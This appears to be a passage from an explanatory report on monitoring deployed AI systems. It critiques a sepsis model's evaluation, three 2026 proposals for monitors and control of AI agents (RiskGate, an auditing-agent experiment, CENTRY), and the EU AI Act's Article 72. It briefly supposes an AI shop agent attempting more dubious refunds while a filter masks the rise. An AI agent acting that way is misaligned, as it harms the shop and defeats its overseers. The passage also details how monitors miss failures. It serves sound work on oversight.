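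In 2024, Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, tested how the model's accuracy depended on when it made its predictions. Predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis ranked patients correctly 62% of the time. Excluding predictions made after doctors had begun to act on a suspicion of sepsis lowered the figure to roughly 50%, no better than chance. The model had apparently learned partly from the doctors' own tests and treatments. A monitor that compared all its scores with the final diagnoses would have credited the model with detecting sepsis that doctors already suspected.

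An evaluation can also measure whether patients do better. Boussina and colleagues (2024) studied another sepsis model, COMPOSER, in two emergency departments at the University of California San Diego. After the departments introduced it, the death rate among patients with sepsis was 1.9 percentage points, or 17%, lower than expected. This result is more useful than a measure of accuracy, but it comes from a before-and-after comparison, so other changes in care could explain some of the improvement.

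Developers of AI agents can expect the same difficulty when they block suspicious actions. If the shop adds a filter that stops dubious refunds, the number of wrongly paid refunds will fall even if the agent attempts more of them. The shop should therefore count attempted as well as completed refunds, and have people review a random sample of what the filter blocks. Where withholding an intervention is harmless, withholding it for a small random group gives the cleanest comparison. Withholding sepsis alerts would require an ethical review, and a hospital might instead introduce the alerts ward by ward in random order.

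### Three recent proposals

Several papers from 2026 propose complete systems for monitoring deployed AI. In *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, Marín and Chaudhary (2026) describe RiskGate, software that decides whether to allow each action of an AI agent. RiskGate pools each user segment's record with the global record, giving the segment's record a weight of N/(N + κ) after N observations. This is the credibility formula, but with κ fixed at 500 for transaction outcomes and 300 for tool calls. Marín and Chaudhary call these values heuristic defaults and recommend checking them on real traffic.

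For rare events, the default values of κ would be far too low. If an outcome has a rate of 30 per 100,000 that typically differs by half between segments, the formula gives a κ of about 13,000. A segment with one event in 500 observations has a raw rate of 200 per 100,000. Its estimated rate would be 115 per 100,000 with κ at 500 and about 36 with κ at 13,000 (calculated for this reference).

RiskGate also adjusts its alarm thresholds by trial and error, with a discount factor of 0.999 per step. If each of the shop's conversations were one step, RiskGate's memory would cover about 20 minutes of traffic. Marín and Chaudhary acknowledge that the labels needed to judge a decision can arrive hours to months after it, and that their guarantee does not cover delays whose pattern changes.

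The scores behind those adjustments do not create the cautious preference for false alarms over misses that the paper describes. A false alarm scores −2 and a missed problem −1, which the paper also says reflects operational costs. On their own, these penalties would favour misses over false alarms. However, a correct block earns 1.5 and a correct approval 0.5, so each mistake scores 2.5 points less than the correct decision. The best rule is therefore to block when the probability of a problem exceeds 50%, which favours neither mistake.

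The initial thresholds have a better basis, because RiskGate simulates 5,000 samples of normal behaviour and sets the threshold so that the two data streams together raise a false alarm in at most 1% of checks. But that limit applies to each check, so the chance of at least one false alarm over 100 independent checks could reach 63%. Since RiskGate's automatic control can only tighten its restrictions, a person would have to undo the effect of each false alarm. The paper traces two invented attacks through the system and leaves measuring its performance to later work, so it provides no field evidence.

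In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) expected variation in monitoring results to distinguish runs with errors from clean ones. They had an early-stage auditing agent process 120 synthetic sets of company documents in 220 runs, 100 of which contained one planted error. The monitors' findings looked the same with and without the errors, because the agent treated every document as an invoice and this fault hid any effect of the planted errors.

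The monitors produced 10,453 findings, of which 243 went to people for investigation based on fixed severity levels. Boston and colleagues present this 43-fold reduction as a success of their triage, but 220 of the 243 came from hidden files that the test software had wrongly counted as documents. The experiment therefore supports a more modest practice than the one it tested. Before relying on a monitor's counts, a team should plant known failures in the stream and check that the monitor can tell them from normal use.

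The most ambitious proposal is Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*. It treats risk as a hidden state that changes slowly and has three sources: the data, the hardware and the model. The system repeats a cycle of four steps:

1. Measure how far the AI system's latest interactions differ from the prediction.
2. Infer which of the three sources could explain the difference.
3. Update the statistical model and the policy for controlling the AI system.
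4. Predict the next interactions.

CENTRY extends the random-walk idea from one rate to several hidden causes and can act on its estimates, for example by changing how the system uses the model when it looks risky. Banerjee and Raju prove limits on false alarms and detection delay under stated assumptions.

The causes are hard to tell apart. Banerjee and Raju say that behaviour alone may not uniquely identify the three contributions, and that their division is a first approximation. It also leaves out human oversight and the deployment context unless someone adds them. The shop's fault in week 5 came from a mismatch between version 2 and an external tool, which doesn't fit neatly into any of the three sources. CENTRY is so far supported only by theorems and an illustrative example, so there is no field evidence that its diagnoses would be right. A team could get much of the practical benefit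 by logging the date of every change to the model, tools and prompts, and checking which change preceded a rise in the rate.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union has made monitoring after release a legal duty for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of a medical device. The shop's agent would probably fall outside this category. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, the provider must:

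- set up and document a monitoring system in proportion to the technology and its risks;
- actively and systematically collect, document and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime;
- use the data to evaluate whether the system still complies with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems;
- analyse its interaction with other AI systems, where relevant;
- base all this on a written monitoring plan, which forms part of the technical documentation.

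Providers of certain products that already have a monitoring plan under other EU laws can add these elements to it, if the result gives equivalent protection.

Article 72 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, as the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert records. But the amending regulation of 8 July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, postponed the rules that define high-risk systems and set their requirements. These rules will apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Until then, Article 72 has little practical force, because it requires providers to monitor compliance with requirements that do not yet apply. Systems already on the market by the relevant date generally fall under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public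 authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

The amendment also changed what the Commission must publish about the plan. According to an April 2026 page of the AI Act Service Desk, the Commission had proposed to stop prescribing a harmonised plan, to give businesses more flexibility. The final text instead requires it to adopt guidance, including a template, by 2 September 2027. Article 72 itself does not require a forecast, a sample size, a false-alarm rate or a detection delay. Unless the guidance requires more, a provider could therefore follow the article's wording with a plan to collect a great deal of data, without specifying what result would count as a problem.
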